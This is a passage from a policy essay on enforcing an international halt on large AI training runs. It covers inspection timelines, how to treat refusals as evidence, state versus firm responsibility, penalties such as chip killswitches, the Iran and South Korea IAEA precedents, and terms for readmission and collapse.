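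Refusing an inspection is also evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal as itself a violation, with a presumption that the party is hiding something worse. If 60% of guilty parties and 10% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 45% to 83%.

### How long the coalition has to decide

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a party with a concern notifies the suspected party, the director-general and the Executive Council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the Council can request documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site.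 If the Council took two days to decide, inspectors would arrive eight days after the first notice.

At the efficiency assumed earlier for hidden sites, one with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in eight days. That is nearly three times the limit in the draft, but only about a quarter of 10^25 FLOP and 0.3% of 10^27 FLOP. The timetable is therefore too slow to enforce the draft's limit, but it would leave ample time if the limit were 10^25 FLOP or higher.

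The delay also gives a guilty party time to hide the evidence. Once the Council calls an inspection, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The draft does not provide for this during the week before, when the suspect already knows about the concern. A party with strong evidence can ask for an inspection immediately, and usually should. It would also help if every notice obliged the suspect to preserve its logs and allowed others to start watching the site, and an innocent party would lose little.

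Waiting for better evidence makes p more accurate but reduces H, because shutting a site cannot stop a run that has already finished. If a week's delay halved the harm that a shutdown could prevent, the coalition would need to be 29% sure of guilt instead of 17%. Faster AI progress makes delay more harmful. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a training run that takes 30 days now will take ten days by the end of that year, but governments will need as long as ever to consult each other. The coalition should therefore agree on defaults in advance. For example, a suspect site could shut automatically after five days without an adequate answer and reopen when one arrives. Penalties that are hard to reverse can wait for a proper finding.

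### Decide whether a state or a firm is responsible

If inspectors find 2,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse that an AI company rents, the company may have deceived its government or followed the government's orders, or a foreign customer may have been operating the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring each state to prevent banned work in its jurisdiction. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states would have to stop the work.

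This rule makes clear who has to act, but not how much a government is to blame. The coalition could decide on the shutdown and the penalty separately. It needs only proof of the banned work to have the site shut within days, and it can take weeks to investigate the government's role before choosing a penalty.

When a firm is the culprit, a sensible compromise is to judge its government mainly by how it responds to the notice. Excusing the government entirely would encourage it to cheat through firms, and punishing it as if it had ordered the violation would discourage it from reporting firms it catches. Suppose a government that was itself deceived would open its files promptly 80% of the time, and one that had ordered the violation would do so 20% of the time. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, prompt access would lower the probability that the government gave the order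 to 20%, and obstruction would raise it to 80%. A second violation of the same kind should bring the full penalty however the government responds, because it has had a chance to fix its controls.

Sometimes the coalition will never find out what happened. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, so that a party cannot split a large violation into small, deniable ones. Random punishment would be very hard to defend in public. Sealing some of the party's chips for a fixed time would have much the same effect, and the coalition could unseal them early if new evidence cleared the party.

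### Who decides, and what they could do

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, an Executive Council that finds a violation could require more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging AI development through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. Before taking them, a state would have to try measures such as sanctions, unless time was short. It would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

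The Council has to be unanimous, so either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own sites, a finding against itself and any resulting sanctions. But a state may take Protective Actions on credible evidence without asking the Council, which reviews them afterwards. The draft therefore makes it harder to inspect one of the two powers than to attack it. This is backwards, because a government that cannot get an inspection may feel it has to choose between doing nothing and using force.

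*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, lets a council of 15 order an inspection by majority vote, and no member has a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and other countries elect the remaining ten. This is a better design for inspecting countries other than the US and China, but those two are unlikely to let a majority of other countries send inspectors into their military sites.

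The annotated draft also presumes that anyone who does unauthorised AI development above its limits is trying to build superintelligence, so the coalition doesn't have to prove intent. But taken literally, the presumption would cover a company that passed the limit through an accounting error, and the draft allows force against work "aimed at" superintelligence. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate offers some protection, but it would be safer to let the accused rebut the presumption.

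The two powers could instead give each other a fixed number of inspections a year that need no approval. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 each, though only at declared facilities. Each government would have to accept more under a quota for suspected sites, but it would know the maximum number of inspections it could face. Both drafts already cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

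### How the Security Council handled Iran

When the IAEA's 35-member board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the Security Council. The report imposes no penalty by itself, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC. NIAC recounts that the board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it the following February. The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and imposed sanctions in December, 15 months after the board's finding. In that time, the hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 16 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

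The 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions, included a mechanism, known as snapback, that kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. If a permanent member vetoed that vote, the sanctions would still return.

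The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. President Trump objected to the terms themselves, including limits that would expire, and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 in response to the American withdrawal, removed monitoring equipment in 2022 and barred about a third of the IAEA's core group of experienced inspectors in 2023. Proof from inspectors that one party is complying cannot make a more powerful party keep its own commitments.

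When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most Security Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use it. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, though Russia and China do not accept that they did. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that a year later the two still refused to recognise the committee that oversees the sanctions, which effectively blocked its work. Snapback kept a veto from blocking the decision to restore sanctions, but it could not make powerful states carry that decision out.

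| Procedure | Who can start or approve a response | What one opposed great power can do |
|---|---|---|
| Referral by the IAEA | The board refers, then the Security Council decides | Veto any penalty if it is a permanent member |
| Snapback | Any participant in the deal | Refuse to apply the restored sanctions |
| Scher agreement | The United States and China together | Block inspections, findings and sanctions if it is one of the two |
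| Annotated treaty draft | A majority of 15 council members | Vote against, then refuse to cooperate |

### What force did to inspections in Iran

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing the next day, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. The United States joined the bombing. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant but had still not let anyone inspect it by November 2026.

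The bombing set back enrichment, but inspectors also lost track of the uranium. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* reports that the agency admits it cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment continues. Earlier estimates included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports more strikes on nuclear facilities.

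On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed. Their opposition makes action by the Council unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", while its president offered inspections as part of a wider agreement. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

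An attack on a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips inside but not those the party had already moved, and the party would probably expel the inspectors who could have looked for them. Copies of a finished model's weights could also survive elsewhere.

Using or threatening force also makes a refusal harder to interpret, since an honest government may not want to show its sites to a country that might bomb them. The earlier calculation assumed that a tenth of innocent parties would refuse, so a refusal raised the probability of guilt from 45% to 83%. If the threat of attack made half of them refuse, a refusal would raise the probability only to about 50%.

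### Choose penalties that a party will believe

Scher and colleagues include the use of force in their draft because they think clear consequences deter better, and they want to deter even governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a small state but weak for the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. A war between them could be as bad as the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

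A smaller penalty can deter better than a larger one if the party is sure to suffer it when caught. Suppose a party would gain 1 from undetected cheating and lose 100 if attacked, but it sees only a 2% chance that anyone would attack. Its expected loss if caught is 2, so by the earlier formula the coalition needs a detection probability of at least 33%. If the party were instead certain to lose 4 when caught, the minimum would fall to 20%.

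Losing access to new chips is a more believable penalty, because the Technical Body would already have to approve every transfer. It would hurt a country that imports chips more than one that makes its own, and it would not affect chips the country already has. For those, Scher and colleagues mention killswitches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. They also suggest locks that would disable new chips unless several parties regularly approved their continued use. As with snapback, the penalty would take effect unless others agreed to prevent it.

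Aarne and Petrie warn that if one party's signature is enough to renew a licence, a cheat can renew its own, but if everyone has to sign, any party can threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing. Three or more blocs could require a majority, although two of them might then act together against the third. If the only parties are the United States and China, there is no such middle option, so each could either license itself or shut down the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips fall back to a basic set of permitted uses when a licence expires. A dispute would then stop research but not the AI services that hospitals and businesses use, which would make the penalty easier to impose and less disastrous if it was a mistake. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

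### How South Korea recovered a clean record

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. It also emerged that South Korean scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s. The amounts were less than a gram of each, far too little for a bomb, but some of the uranium had reached 77% enrichment, close to weapons grade. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

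The disclosure came six months after South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect, which widened the country's reporting duties. In November the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. It noted that the quantities were small, that the country had cooperated and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. Inspectors kept investigating, and in 2008 the agency concluded for the first time that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

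Critics suspected that the board had gone easy on an American ally. The small scale of the work and South Korea's cooperation were good reasons for leniency, but the board had not set out in advance how much each would count. A coalition should decide how much such factors count before it knows whether the first violator will be an ally or a rival.

The precedent is encouraging for small violations that a party helps to investigate. It is less helpful if a party has already trained a banned model. Inspectors could account for South Korea's uranium, but they cannot prove that someone has deleted every copy of the model. Researchers will also remember any better training method they discovered, so a defector can give up its chips and still keep much of what it gained.

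### Set the terms for readmission

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover if the violation has not given the defector too large an advantage. They observe that finding one secret data centre makes people wonder whether there are others, and suggest that the defector temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to make up for the lost trust.

Suppose the discovery leaves a 50% probability that the party has another hidden site. If each independent search has a 30% chance of finding such a site, the coalition needs 13 searches that find nothing to bring the probability below 1%, the standard suggested earlier for relaxing inspections. If fuller access to buildings, financial records and staff raised that chance to 60%, six searches would be enough. Intrusive inspection therefore also lets an honest party regain trust sooner, and the coalition should present it that way.

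The following conditions seem defensible because each one deals with a danger that the violation created or revealed:

- The party stops the banned work and gives a full account of it, which inspectors check against chips, payments and interviews.
- It surrenders the chips it used, and hands over or deletes the resulting model as far as anyone can verify.
- It admits inspectors to places related to the violation, including military ones, under rules that protect unrelated secrets.
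- It fixes the weakness that allowed the violation, for instance by prosecuting a firm that lied or protecting staff who report.
- It returns to the strictest inspection class until searches meet a standard that the coalition published beforehand.

If a banned model may still exist, the coalition also has to monitor the party's inference, because copies of the model could do research on ordinary declared chips. The monitoring might have to continue for as long as the halt lasts.

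Demanding that a country change its government or accept permanently inferior status would be harder to justify. Neither would show where the hidden chips are, and a party that could never recover its standing would have little reason to cooperate. The coalition can treat firms more harshly, and could permanently ban a company from AI development because others can do its permitted work. But a halt that excluded the United States or China would do little to stop frontier training.

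A party that reports its own violation should get a lighter penalty, but not lighter inspection, because it may have confessed to a small violation to distract from a larger one. The inspectorate should decide when a party has met the published standard. If that decision needed the Council's unanimous approval, a rival could block the party's return to good standing for commercial reasons.

Sometimes inspectors have to return before the political dispute ends. In November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards normal inspections in Iran, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Inspectors had visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September. A coalition could similarly start by recounting chips at undisputed sites. These visits would keep both sides in contact, but they should not count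 as evidence about sites that remain closed.

### If the halt collapses

A halt that relies on inspection leaves most AI chips in place. Aarne and Petrie warn that if the halt collapsed, the parties could immediately turn this idle or restricted capacity to banned work, setting off an extremely fast and dangerous race. One million H100-equivalents running at half speed could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days. If chip production had continued during the halt, the race could begin with more computing power than the parties had when the halt began.

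Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips under monitoring instead, because scrapping them would deprive everyone of the benefits of existing AI. Under the draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

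The parties could slow a restart more cheaply by keeping surplus chips under joint seal, storing some in third countries, or separating them into small groups with slow connections. But these measures slow the victim of cheating as well as the cheat. If a defector already had a secret cluster and its rival needed six months to restart, the delay would lengthen the defector's lead. A delay of a few weeks is probably a better target, because it gives governments time to talk but is too short for anyone to win in the meantime.

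The parties could also agree beforehand on a limited response to a breach. If one of them trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, the others could train up to the same level while inspections and the remaining limits continued. This would make cheating less rewarding without ending the halt, although each such response would allow more dangerous models. It would work only if the parties could still see what the others were training, and Iran's response to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal suggests that inspectors may lose access early in a dispute.
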